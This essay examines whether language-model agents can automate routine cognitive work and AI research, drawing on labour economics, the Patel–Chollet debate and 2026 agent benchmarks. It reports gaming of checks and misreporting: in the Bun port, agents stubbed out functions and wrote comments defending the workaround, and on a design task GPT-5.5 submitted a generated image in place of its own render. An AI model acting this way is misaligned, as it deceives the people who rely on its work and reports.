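# Whether routine cognitive work and AI research need fluid intelligence or can be automated by language-model agents

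## The question and its terms

Language-model agents are AI programs that work on a computer with little supervision, writing and running code, reading documents, and acting on what they find. Some researchers think these agents can automate most human cognitive work, including AI research, without the kind of intelligence people use on problems they have never met before. They argue that most of this work is routine, and that AI research consists largely of patiently testing the obvious next idea. Critics reply that such automation leaves out the creative steps on which general intelligence, or the next advance in AI, depends. Both sides use terms from labour economics, psychology and machine learning, but not always with their original meanings.

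On an ordinary working day, an AI researcher sees that the loss of a small language model she is training (a measure of how badly it predicts the next word) has flattened out sooner than she expected. She decides to spend the day on this before turning to two other things on her list. She guesses that the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model's parameters, shrinks too early. She designs a test of three learning-rate schedules, with the same data and computing budget for each. She plans two runs per schedule, from different random starting points, to have some chance of telling a real difference from luck. She writes the code, starts the six runs, and reads the loss curves in the afternoon. One schedule comes out ahead, but only in one of its two runs. Now she has to decide whether to repeat the test, try it on a larger model, or drop the idea and suspect the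 data instead.

That day contains seven steps: choosing a problem, proposing an idea, designing the experiment, writing the code, running it, interpreting the result and deciding what to do next. Several of them look like applications of things she already knew. Textbooks explain controlled comparisons, many public programs contain a learning-rate schedule, and she took the idea itself from a familiar list of things to try. The ambiguous result is harder to classify. If the curves had taken a shape nobody had seen before, she would have needed abduction, which means proposing a new explanation for an observation, and she could not have found that explanation on a list. No manual explains why this problem was worth a day's work, either; researchers call that kind of judgment taste. Much of the disagreement is about how many research days resemble this one and how much depends on the others.

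### Routine work and tacit knowledge

Economists were dividing jobs into steps of this kind well before language models existed. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, treated work as a series of tasks and asked which of them a computer can perform. They called a task "routine" if a machine can accomplish it by following explicit programmed rules. Their examples included record-keeping, calculation and the repetitive parts of a bank teller's job. They called a task "nonroutine" if people do not understand its rules well enough to put them into code. These tasks included medical diagnosis, legal writing, managing others, and forming and testing hypotheses, which is roughly what our researcher does. Nonroutine tasks are not necessarily difficult, since they also included driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a personal cheque,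 which most adults manage without much thought.

Their formal model is short. Output Q depends on routine labour L_R, nonroutine labour L_N and computer capital C:

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) · L_N^β, with β between 0 and 1.

Computers and routine workers are added together inside the bracket, which makes them perfect substitutes, so cheaper computing lowers what routine work can earn. Nonroutine labour multiplies the bracket, so one more unit of it raises output by β · ((L_R + C) / L_N)^(1−β), which grows as C grows. A researcher is therefore worth more when her calculations cost almost nothing, as long as she still forms the hypotheses.

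American data from 1960 to 1998 fit this picture reasonably well. Autor and colleagues combined official descriptions of what each occupation requires with census and survey records of who held which job, then ranked each later year's average task levels against the 1960 distribution. By 1998, the average for nonroutine analytic tasks had risen from the 50th percentile to about the 59th, while the average for routine cognitive tasks had fallen to about the 44th. The shifts were concentrated in industries that computerized quickly, though this is a correlation across industries and doesn't prove that computers caused them. The same shifts appeared within education groups and among both men and women, so better schooling or women's changing place in the workforce is unlikely to have been the main cause.

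To explain why so much everyday work resisted programming, the three economists drew on the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell." Studying the theory of the motor car, for example, does not replace a driver's skill. Economists now use the term "Polanyi's paradox" for the problem that people cannot program a machine to do a task they perform easily when they cannot state the rules they follow. Polanyi's remark remains central to Autor's work on AI. In his MIT lecture slides, *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Autor (2026) separates explicit knowledge, meaning fully specified rules and procedures, from tacit knowledge, which people often acquire through immersion and practice. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2024), he described the inability to master tasks requiring tacit knowledge as the Achilles' heel of computing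 before AI.

Machine learning can automate a task without anyone spelling out its rules. To build a program that reads cheques, an engineer collects images of digits that people have labelled, and a training procedure adjusts a neural network's parameters until its answers match the labels. If the training goes well, the network also classifies new images correctly. Any rules it has learned are in its parameters, where the engineer usually cannot read them. Language models extend this approach from labelled images to text. By training on a very large body of documents, they learn to draft contracts or repair programs without being given explicit rules. Autor and colleagues noted in a 2003 footnote that pattern-recognizing software such as neural networks was under development but had played little part in the computer revolution until then.

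The older definition of a routine task combined two properties: the task follows a known procedure, and someone can write that procedure as code. Machines that learn from examples can do tasks that have the first property but not the second. A definition that accounts for this keeps only the first, so a task is routine if one can do it by following a known procedure, whether or not anyone has written it down. On this wider definition, an uneventful drive across town is routine. Whether research is routine becomes an open question. Autor and colleagues classed forming hypotheses as nonroutine because nobody could program it, which is now a weaker reason. There may be a better one, but it would have to show that known methods are not enough, which is a stronger claim than that nobody can state them.

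### What the worker brings

Whether a known method exists is a fact about the task, but psychologists draw a related distinction about the person performing it. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve problems for which one has no learned method, and crystallized intelligence is accumulated knowledge and learned methods. The psychologist Raymond Cattell formulated the theory in 1943, after Donald Hebb had presented a similar pair of concepts and the two had corresponded about them. It rejects the assumption that intelligence is a single ability. According to Ghisletta and Lecerf's reviewed bibliography, *Crystallized and Fluid Intelligence*, the evidence comes largely from studies of how abilities develop and from factor analysis, a statistical technique for finding groups of tests on which people's scores rise and fall together. In *Theory of fluid and crystallized intelligence* (1963),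 Cattell reported what he called a critical experiment on the theory.

The same problem can require either ability, depending on who is solving it. A bright child who has never seen algebra needs some ingenuity to solve 3x + 5 = 20, while her teacher needs almost none. In people, fluid intelligence helps with learning, so knowing many methods is some evidence of fluid intelligence. This is why an employer can learn something from a hard professional examination about how a candidate will handle unfamiliar work. It is much less clear that the same inference holds for a language model, which learned its methods differently and from far more text than any person could read. François Chollet, an AI researcher, therefore distinguishes skill, which is performance on a given task however it was acquired, from general intelligence, which is efficiency at acquiring skill on new tasks. Many others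 use "general intelligence" to mean the ability to do most human work, and this difference in usage explains a good deal of apparent disagreement.

A language model on its own produces text in response to text and then stops. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can act, read the results and choose its next step. The software around the model, known as a harness or scaffold, supplies the tools, the memory and the instructions. If one of the six training runs crashes because the machine has run out of memory, the harness passes the error message to the model, the model responds with a command that halves the number of examples processed at a time, the harness executes the command, and the run starts again. Most programmers know this remedy, so the fix did not require fluid intelligence. In principle the same loop could cover all seven steps of the day, including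 the choice of problem, but that does not settle whether a given step draws on stored methods or on something more.

### Three claims

With these terms in place, it is possible to separate three claims that people often run together:

- **Claim A:** most cognitive work is routine, in the sense that learned methods suffice for it.
- **Claim B:** AI research is mostly work of that kind.
- **Claim C:** automating AI research would lead to general intelligence.

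Claim A can be true even if claim B is false, because AI researchers are a tiny fraction of the people who do cognitive work. If every one of them spent all day on problems that no known method fits, the share of cognitive work that is routine would hardly change. Research may be unusual in this respect, since a group gains little from rediscovering what a known procedure already delivers. But much of the research day described above went into code, controls and waiting for runs to finish, and most of that would be familiar to the office worker. Evidence that agents can process insurance claims is therefore little evidence for or against their ability to do AI research.

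Claim B, in turn, can hold without claim C. Suppose that nine-tenths of research consists of obvious experiments and that agents take over all of it. The outcome could be a long series of small improvements to existing systems, while the idea that general intelligence needs lay in the remaining tenth. How much such a remainder holds things up depends on how easily more of one kind of work can make up for less of another. Autor presents a formula, from the economists Jones and Tonetti, for the gain from making one part of production infinitely productive. If that part accounts for a share s of costs, and σ (below 1) measures how readily the parts substitute for one another, output rises by a factor of

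(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

Software makes up about 2 percent of GDP, so with σ at one-half, even infinitely productive software would raise output by only about 2 percent. If the automated share of research were nine-tenths, the same σ would allow a tenfold increase in research output. That would be an enormous acceleration, but still a finite one, limited by whoever does the last tenth of the work. The nine-tenths is an invented figure and the right value of σ for research is unknown, but the choice of σ matters a great deal. In a 2025 model by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, automating AI research can produce explosive growth. Autor points out that the model sets σ to 1 within each sector, which removes bottlenecks by construction.

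The case for claim C usually rests on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. Agents without fluid intelligence could conceivably build a system that has it, because a search can find something the searcher lacks if it covers the right region of possible designs and there is a test for success. The main dispute is over whether tinkering with present systems covers the right region.

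The claim also depends on what "general intelligence" means. If it means the ability to do most human work, then a system that had automated most cognitive work would already be close to it by definition, with or without any contribution from AI research. That conclusion doesn't follow from Chollet's definition. He argued in a 2024 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, that automating many jobs would still not amount to intelligence.

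The best evidence on claim A would be agents holding down whole jobs for months while the work changes, since a test made of isolated tasks leaves out much of what might be unfamiliar. Claim B depends on how past advances in AI came about, and on how far agents get when they have to choose the problem as well as run the experiment. Testing claim C would mean measuring whether systems produced by automated research learn unfamiliar tasks from less experience than their predecessors needed, rather than whether they score higher on familiar ones.

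An agent that completes a task may have used a method it had already learned or worked one out on the spot, and the finished product can look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, an investigator needs independent reason to think that no method was available, for instance because the puzzle is new or because everyone who tried the mathematical problem had failed to solve it. Failure is also hard to interpret, because an agent that gives up on an office task may have met something novel or may have lacked the password to the shared drive.

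## The 2024 argument between Dwarkesh Patel and François Chollet

In June 2024, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published an interview with François Chollet, then a researcher at Google. A recurring difficulty in the interview was telling a stored method from an improvised one. Chollet used it to announce a prize of about a million dollars for solving ARC, his collection of small visual puzzles in which the solver has to infer a new rule from a few examples. Patel wanted to know why this mattered for ordinary work. He described a programmer at Google arriving in the morning, and asked when this person does something that "100% cannot be due to fetching some template."

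Patel had to ask Chollet four times, in slightly different words. Chollet first told him to forget about programmers, because every day of every human life is full of things nobody can prepare for. As an example, he pointed out that Patel had never been in that room or interviewed him before. When Patel asked what would reveal that a language model was doing a remote programmer's job, Chollet suggested sending it an ARC puzzle, and Patel objected that this was not part of the job. Chollet then said that programming consists of building mental models of a problem, and that programmers were using language models mainly to look up snippets of code. He expected a boss who had unknowingly hired a model to find out "probably on the first day."

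In these answers, Chollet never named a task in the programmer's day that stored templates cannot handle. His most concrete argument was indirect. He said that if models could write software for problems they had never seen, companies would no longer need software engineers. But a company might keep its engineers because the model does not retain what the team decided last week, or because nobody else can deal with the client. Their continued employment is therefore weak evidence that models cannot solve new problems.

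### Fetching a program and writing one

Chollet's answers rest on his account of how a language model works. Training fits a very large mathematical curve to a body of text. Because the model has a fixed number of parameters, it cannot store every pattern separately, so it builds new ones from pieces it already has. Chollet describes the result as a bank of small programs. When a user types a question, the model retrieves the program that fits and runs it on the new input without changing its parameters.

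Patel offered an example from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which models were scoring about 95 percent. In a class of 30 students, one-fifth are 12 years old, one-third are 13 and one-tenth are 11. How many are some other age? The template is to multiply the total by each fraction and subtract the results from the total, which gives 30 − (6 + 10 + 3) = 11 students. Chollet accepted that applying a template like this is reasoning in one sense of the word. In his second, more demanding sense, reasoning means that a person who has no program for a problem assembles a new one on the spot from pieces of old ones. He called this program synthesis and thought language models were very poor at it.

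Besides ARC, Chollet cited the Caesar cipher, which encodes a message by moving each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of three, CAT becomes FDW; with a shift of nine, LJC. Chollet said that models could handle shifts of three or five, which are common in examples online, but failed at nine. A system that had the general procedure could handle any shift, so he concluded that the models had memorized particular cases. This is decent evidence that those models had learned the cipher narrowly, but weaker evidence about synthesis. The general procedure is well known, so if a model had succeeded at every shift, Chollet could have said that it had retrieved a better template.

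Some listeners thought the models' fixed parameters settled the argument. JWS (2024), a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, largely sided with Chollet in *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast, and the cruxes of scaling to AGI*, arguing that a model learns nothing after training because it starts each session knowing no more than it did at the start of the last. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher, replied in the comments that the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it reads, do change as it works through examples. He added that if this is not learning, then neither is anything a person picks up in under a minute. Greenblatt's argument is stronger, because fixed parameters rule out lasting learning but do not settle whether a model can work out something new within a session.

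Patel believed he had an example of this. Google had given its Gemini 1.5 model a grammar book and a dictionary for a language with fewer than 200 living speakers, and the model could then translate into it. Chollet assumed that the model had found a suitable template in its enormous training data. He had no independent evidence for such a template, but he argued that a model able to pick up new skills this efficiently would do well on ARC, whose puzzles are much simpler than a language. JWS was unsure who had the better argument here.

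In Chollet's view, adding templates to a model increases its skill and the range of jobs it can do, but not its intelligence. According to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he has since traced this distinction to two founders of AI research: Marvin Minsky, who wanted machines to perform tasks that people already do, and John McCarthy, who wanted machines to solve problems without prior preparation. Chollet compares skill to driving on an existing road network and intelligence to building new roads.

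### Drill, interpolation and brute force

Patel first replied that people need drilling too. A baby shown the axioms of set theory would not work out mathematics from them, and schoolchildren spend years repeating similar algebra exercises before they move on to calculus. Chollet conceded much of this. He said that what people learn in school is mostly memorization, that someone who adds two numbers is reusing a stored program, and that synthesis needs stored pieces to work with. He claimed only that people can also do something else. Patel complained that the same ability was called "skill" in a child and "memorization" in a model. The complaint is partly fair, because a student who can solve any quadratic equation has learned something more general than a list of answers, and a model that can do so deserves the same description.

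Patel then asked why creativity could not be interpolation in a space with more dimensions. Interpolation means estimating what lies between known points. If a shop sold 100 umbrellas in May and 140 in July, 120 is a sensible guess for June, but the same method would help little in estimating December's sales. Patel thought that scientists also work by juxtaposing existing ideas and trying slight variations, and that larger models might learn to do this at higher and higher levels.

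What counts as "between" depends on how a system represents its data. If it represents form and subject separately, a sonnet about tax law lies between existing sonnets and existing tax manuals, even if nobody has written one. A piece of work can therefore be new and still be a product of interpolation. But almost any invention can be described in hindsight as a point between older ones, so Patel's suggestion explains little until somebody predicts which points a model can reach.

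Chollet agreed that interpolation can be creative but denied that it was enough to handle every kind of novelty: "If it were, then LLMs would be AGI" (artificial general intelligence). This argument assumes that the models of 2024 had reached the limits of interpolation. Patel suggested instead that they were too small. By his estimate, they had fewer than a trillion parameters, compared with 10 to 30 trillion synapses in a human brain. The comparison is crude, but it implies that larger models will close the gap with humans in generalization, whereas Chollet expected them to gain skill without generalizing any better.

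Some of the disagreement was only about how to describe behavior that both men agreed on. Patel brought up "grokking," in which a neural network learning a kind of arithmetic first memorizes its training examples and, after much more training, switches to a rule that also works on new ones. Chollet explained this by the principle that the shortest program that fits the data tends to generalize best. He called the process "memorization plus regularization," where regularization is pressure towards simpler solutions. When Patel asked whether that was just another name for generalization, Chollet said that it certainly leads to generalization.

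Patel's most effective reply started from Chollet's remark that someone could beat ARC by generating hundreds of millions of similar puzzles and training on them, because some would overlap with the test. Patel asked what good intelligence is if brute force can do that for everything that supposedly requires it. Chollet answered with a comparison to strategy games in which fog covers part of the map. A player could memorize the best route between any two points only if the map were complete and never changed. Real players have seen only part of the map, and that part may have changed since. In this comparison, intelligence is the ability to find a route anyway.

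Chollet then made the concession people mostly remember from the interview, that with memorization "you can automate almost anything as long as it's a static distribution," meaning that the work does not change. Asked whether most jobs are like that, he said "potentially," and he agreed that automating them would be economically valuable, but he still refused to call it intelligence. He also said that memorization is enough for any problem if you can describe the problem and its solution very precisely, which is close to the older definition of routine work in Autor and colleagues.

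### Whether "static" can be defined in advance

Chollet's concession and a remark he made later in the interview both support much of claim A, that learned methods suffice for most cognitive work. He quoted the psychologist Jean Piaget's line that "intelligence is what you use when you don't know what to do," and said that in most situations people do know what to do, because they have been in them before. This can be true even if, as he also claimed, every day is full of novelty. Suppose a programmer makes 200 small decisions in a day and only two of them fit no pattern she knows. Her work is 99 percent routine, but a model that got those two wrong might still fail noticeably within a day. If the model could recognize those two and pass them to a colleague, her employer could automate most of the job.

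How many such decisions there are depends on what "static" means. In statistics, a distribution is static if the probability of meeting each kind of case stays the same over time, so that the model's future tasks come from the same distribution as its training data:

P_later(task) = P_training(task).

Almost no job meets this condition if it is taken literally. Tomorrow's emails will mention people and prices that no earlier email mentioned, and language models often handle them anyway. So Chollet must mean that the tasks stay close enough to the training data, and "close enough" needs a measure. If the measure is whether the model succeeded, no result could count against him, because any success would mean the task was static and the model had a template for it, while any failure would mean the task was novel. His handling of the Gemini translation example comes close to this reasoning.

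Researchers could avoid this circular reasoning by searching the training data for tasks similar to the one at hand, but companies rarely publish that data, and Patel noted that models have been trained on so much data that it is hard to say what is new to them. Researchers could also write new problems and keep them private, as Chollet did with part of ARC, though he acknowledged that some of his puzzles duplicate each other and that others may resemble material online. Neither method measures how much a job changes. To measure that, researchers could ask experienced workers to record which of each month's tasks required a method that did not exist when a given model finished training. They would not tell the workers how the model had done on those tasks, and they would use the record to set the share of novel work before anyone looked at the results.

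It would also show how fast the work changes, which matters to the argument as much as the amount. Chollet pointed out that the space of possible tasks is infinite, so training on millions of them covers zero percent of it. A human career also covers zero percent. Automation depends on which tasks actually come up and whether the developer can retrain the model before too many of them change. If an accountant's rules change every January and the model is updated every February, its knowledge is out of date for one month in twelve. JWS thought Chollet's more fundamental claim was that the world changes too much for any stock of memorized methods, and that Chollet would be much more optimistic about scaling if he believed the world was more predictable. That seems right, and it means that whether a job can be automated depends on how predictable the job is as much as on the model.

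Chollet has since stated the condition in a more testable form. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) write in *ARC Prize 2025* that AI systems which reason before they answer can reliably automate a domain, with no new science, if the training data covers enough of the relevant knowledge and the task provides feedback that a program can verify. Anyone can check the second condition before running a model, but the first is still hard to test because "enough" is not quantified. Much experimental machine learning looks likely to meet both conditions, since the literature is large and a program can measure the loss in a training run. They also place machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce paradigm-shifting innovation "firmly within the realm of science fiction." Their position is therefore compatible with much of claim B, that AI research is mostly routine, but hard to reconcile with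 claim C, that automating it would lead to general intelligence.

### What each side expected to happen

Several predictions in the interview do not depend on the meaning of "memorization," although most of them need some care in reading.

| Prediction, June 2024 | Who made it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| In five years there will be more software engineers, not fewer | Chollet | Cheaper code may raise demand for engineers even if models can solve new problems |
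| An employer would spot a model in a programmer's job, probably on the first day | Chollet | The model may give itself away by its manner and not by its work |
| A language model is unlikely to reach 80 percent on ARC within a year | Chollet | Developers may train on large numbers of similar puzzles |
| Deliberate, step-by-step reasoning will be relatively straightforward to add within a couple of years | Researchers whose view Patel reported; Chollet called this the hard part | People can dispute afterwards what counted as straightforward |

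Patel also asked whether a score of 80 percent would put language models on track for general intelligence. Chollet said "Quite possibly, yes," provided that nobody had trained the model on material meant to anticipate the test. He later said that such a system would probably be a huge milestone but not necessarily general intelligence. By 2025 his view was more modest. In a post that Willison (2025) quotes, he wrote that the first version of ARC was the simplest possible test of fluid intelligence, and that passing it shows a system has some fluid intelligence but reveals little about how close it is to a human.

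One commenter on the forum accused Chollet of inconsistency, arguing that if ARC measures true intelligence, a high score should impress him, and if it doesn't, a low score should not worry anyone else. But a test can be easy enough that failing it is revealing while passing it is not, and Chollet's 2025 description of ARC fits this pattern. In 2024, however, he had given a high score more significance, and a sceptic who lowers the significance of a test after the fact should offer a new one. Chollet did say in the interview that he would change his mind if he saw a critical mass of cases in which a model adapts on the fly to tasks that are truly novel relative to its training data.

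Patel, who said at the end of the debate that he had been playing devil's advocate, later came to doubt that models were ready for whole jobs, but for a different reason than Chollet's. In a June 2025 essay (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), he called the best models "baby general intelligence" but estimated that less than 25 percent of white-collar employment would disappear if AI progress stopped there. He thought models were held back by their inability to improve with practice. He compared using one to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after a single mistake and handing written notes to the next. If he is right, an employer might be happy with a model on the first day and notice the problem only after six months, when a human editor would have learned the firm's preferences and the model would not. If Chollet is right, agents should fail early, on unfamiliar problems. Records of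 when and where agents fail at real jobs could therefore help distinguish the two explanations.

Greenblatt replied that this is a difference of degree. Models were worse than people at judging whether they had done something well and learned less from each attempt, but they were improving at both. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo expected developers to work around the problem by training models on new workplace data weekly, and eventually daily. If that worked, it would also weaken the argument that the world keeps changing, because the models' templates would change along with the work.

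### The route to general intelligence

Asked what would get beyond templates, Chollet proposed combining two techniques with opposite weaknesses. Deep learning uses computing power efficiently, because at each step it gets a signal showing which direction reduces the error, but it needs many examples. Program search tries combinations of basic operations until one fits. Two or three examples can be enough, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with their length. With 100 operations to choose from, there are 10 billion possible sequences of five and 10^20 of ten. He wanted a neural network to suggest which combinations to try, much as a chess player considers only a few of the legal moves.

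This proposal blurs the line between fetching and synthesis. Chollet said that a language model fine-tuned on a puzzle recombines millions of stored pieces in a shallow way, while a classical search program recombines one or two hundred pieces in a deep way. He described the two as the same thing at different ends of a spectrum. If so, there is no yes-or-no answer to whether a model can only fetch, and it is more useful to ask how much recombination a piece of work takes.

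Chollet amended his account six months later, after OpenAI's o3 model did well on ARC. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), he summed up the older models as "memorize, fetch, apply" and wrote that OpenAI's new series had fixed their inability to recombine knowledge for new tasks. He suspected that o3 searches through many chains of written reasoning steps while another model judges them, though he called this speculation. He took the result as proof that progress requires new ideas, because no amount of extra computing would have got the same performance out of GPT-4. The researchers Patel had cited could equally call o3's new method the add-on they had expected. Patel sensibly observed in his 2025 essay that training a model to solve problems with checkable answers seems simple in retrospect, yet by his count it took two years to get from GPT-4 to the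 first such model.

Patel and Chollet said little directly about automating AI research, but Chollet's complaint about the field is relevant. He argued that OpenAI had set back progress towards general intelligence by perhaps five to ten years, partly by ending the open publication of leading research and partly by drawing everyone into work on language models. He said progress was faster in 2015 or 2016, even though far fewer people worked in AI, because they explored more directions, whereas now everyone was doing "some variation of the same thing." These are one researcher's impressions, and nobody can observe what the field would have found otherwise. If he is right, agents that run thousands more variations would add to the concentration on one approach.

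Patel saw more value in such variations. He noted that Gemini 1.5 Flash performed about as well as GPT-4 had a year earlier, at one fifty-seventh of the price for output, and he took this as a sign that many easy improvements to existing designs remained. A price drop that large is a substantial return on research, whether or not the new model was any better at problems it had never seen.

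## Software and office work done by agents

Claim A, that learned methods suffice for most cognitive work, was hard to test in 2024 because agents could finish very few whole jobs. By 2026 they had finished some large ones. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner recounts how he and a group of agents translated Bun, a program developers use to run and package JavaScript code, into the programming language Rust. The original program had 535,496 lines, and the translation took 11 days in May 2026. Sumner created Bun and now works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the model that did the translating.

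### Porting Bun

Sumner had written Bun in Zig, a language in which programmers release memory by hand. If they release the same memory twice, or use it after releasing it, the program can crash, and Bun had a long list of such bugs. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes before the program runs. Sumner estimates that porting Bun to Rust by hand would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year, working on nothing else, so his team would never have done it.

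Such projects also tend to overrun. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes a typical case in which a team expects to need nine months but takes 18 or more to catch up, because its colleagues keep adding features to the old program. In Chollet's terms, the work is not static over that many months, although it is very nearly static over 11 days.

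Sumner made the main decisions before the agents wrote any code. He chose to port everything at once and to translate almost line by line, so that his team would still recognize the program. He then spent about three hours with Claude, Anthropic's model, deciding which Rust construct should replace each common Zig pattern, and Claude wrote a guide from those decisions. Other agents documented how long each piece of data stays in use, which a Rust program has to make explicit. Sumner read both documents and tried the procedure on three files before starting it on all 1,448.

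Each file went through a loop in which one agent wrote the Rust version, two more looked for mistakes in it, and a fourth applied the corrections. About 64 agents worked at a time, and at their fastest they produced 1,300 lines a minute, though none of this code worked yet. The compiler reported some 16,000 errors, which the agents fixed in a similar loop. Then they turned to Bun's tests. In the first full run on the project's test servers, 972 test files failed, and two days later the number had fallen to 23.

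While the agents worked, Sumner mostly fixed the procedure they followed. About two minutes into the full run, agents began shelving and discarding each other's unfinished changes, so he banned the commands they were using. Later, when he wanted the code to compile, some agents replaced the troublesome functions with empty stubs and added long comments defending the workaround. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

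The agents could work like this because the new Bun was supposed to do whatever the old one did, with few exceptions. The tests were in a third language, TypeScript, so they ran unchanged on both versions, and on one Linux system they made 1,386,826 separate checks. When Sumner started Bun in 2021, he had to decide what a new JavaScript tool should do, and no existing test could have shown whether he had decided well.

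Despite the many checks, some errors got through. Sumner counts 19 known regressions (things that worked before the port and broke after it), all since fixed. Most came from lines that look alike in the two languages but behave differently. In one place, the Zig code added a file to a list while checking a condition. The Rust version of that check is left out of released builds, so the released Bun never added the file. Rust's documentation describes this behavior, so the agent's mistake was a slip on familiar material.

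The model use would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. All these figures come from an interested party, but outsiders can check part of the result. Willison searched his installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and found the names of 563 Rust source files, apparently from the new Bun. The port is good evidence that a year of skilled programming can be routine in the wide sense, once somebody has chosen the job and built a reliable way to check the work.

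### Two tests of paid work

Most office work has no existing version to copy and no large set of automatic checks, so researchers need human judges to measure how well agents do it. The two best-known attempts produced very different results.

For OpenAI's test, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, had professionals with an average of 14 years' experience write 1,320 tasks based on their own work, covering 44 occupations. One task is to prepare a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment; another is to turn two field investigators' notes into a report on an insurance claim. The average task takes an expert seven hours. Other professionals from the same occupation then compare a model's result with a human expert's, without being told which is which. In 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6 percent of the comparisons on a subset of 220 tasks. By February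 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74 percent, according to Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 240 projects, mostly from freelancers, each with a brief, the necessary files and the professional's own result. The projects had taken the professionals an average of 29 hours, with a median of 11.5. Judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version and whether it meets the brief as well as the human one. In October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5 percent of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5. The newsletter Import AI (2026) gives the July figure as 16.1 percent. Some of the increase probably comes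 from a more generous setup. Agents originally had one hour per project, and they now have up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticizes the first one's work.

In February 2026, the top scores on the two tests were 74 percent and 4 percent. The greater length of the freelance projects doesn't explain the gap well. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they had taken people, agents did no worse on the longer ones. Agents took minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled professional can do quickly.

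The kind of work explains more of the gap. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing that ends in a document or spreadsheet. The Remote Labor Index is weighted towards results that a judge can inspect by eye or ear, such as animations, 3D models and musical arrangements. Making these often requires an agent to operate design software through a graphical interface, which agents do badly. In the earlier evaluations, some of the standard programs did not run on the agents' Linux machines. A video advertisement for a tree-care company is no more novel than a report on an insurance claim. The lower score is therefore poor evidence that freelance work needs more fluid intelligence.

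The higher score is also limited because Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge, proprietary software or conversations with other people, and they put the full context into the instructions. In both tests, the agent gets one brief and hands in one result. Brand and Burnham argue that even if agents scored nearly perfectly, people would keep their jobs but delegate more of their tasks and spend more time planning and checking.

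Checking an agent's work can be laborious. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a render of its own crude 3D model, and a client would have had to open the model to find out. An AI judge tried by the Center for AI Safety passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.25 percent.

### Small error rates in long tasks

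METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, largely in software, and fits a curve to how an agent's success rate falls as the human time rises. The agent's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses one-half. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), the horizon was 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, though a correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. In May, METR listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Success on the Remote Labor Index does not fall with task length, so a 16-hour horizon in software is weak evidence of how agents would do on 16 hours of design work.

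Few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time, so METR also reports an 80 percent horizon, which is necessarily shorter. The reason is mostly arithmetic. If a task has n steps, the agent gets each one right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the result, then

P(success) = pⁿ.

An agent that is 99 percent reliable at each step completes a 20-step task about 82 percent of the time, and at 95 percent reliability the figure falls to about 36 percent. Similarly, if an agent had a constant chance per hour of making a mistake that ruins the task, a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours would imply an 80 percent horizon of about five hours and a 99 percent horizon of about 14 minutes. Real success rates need not decline this way, but an agent can clearly perform impressively on average and still need supervision.

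Checks make an agent much more likely to complete a long task correctly. Suppose an agent gets each step right 95 percent of the time, and tests catch nine out of ten of its mistakes, which it then corrects. The chance of an uncorrected mistake falls from 5 percent to 0.5 percent per step, and the agent completes 20 steps successfully about 90 percent of the time. The Bun port had far more than 20 steps and would almost certainly have failed without the compiler and the tests.

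Failing on rare, unfamiliar decisions can make an agent as unreliable as a small error rate across all decisions. The programmer in the earlier example makes 200 decisions a day, two of which fit no pattern she knows. An agent that handles the other 198 perfectly but has an even chance of getting each of those two right would get through a day without a mistake one time in four, and through a five-day week about one time in a thousand. A second agent that handles unfamiliar decisions as well as familiar ones, but gets 1 percent of all decisions wrong, would have a faultless day about 13 percent of the time. An employer would find both agents unreliable, although only the first lacks fluid intelligence. A researcher could tell them apart by giving each agent the same day's work many times. The first agent's mistakes would always fall on the same two decisions, while the second's would be scattered.

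### From more code to more software

Company records show what happens when agents are introduced into existing work. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

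AI tools probably account for only part of this. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting the tools, relative to colleagues in the same month. Their main estimate was that output rose to 1.46 times its earlier level. Two methods that compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted gave smaller effects, roughly 14 to 18 percent, and neither result was statistically significant by the usual standard. The researchers argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. Developers also chose when to start using the tools, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

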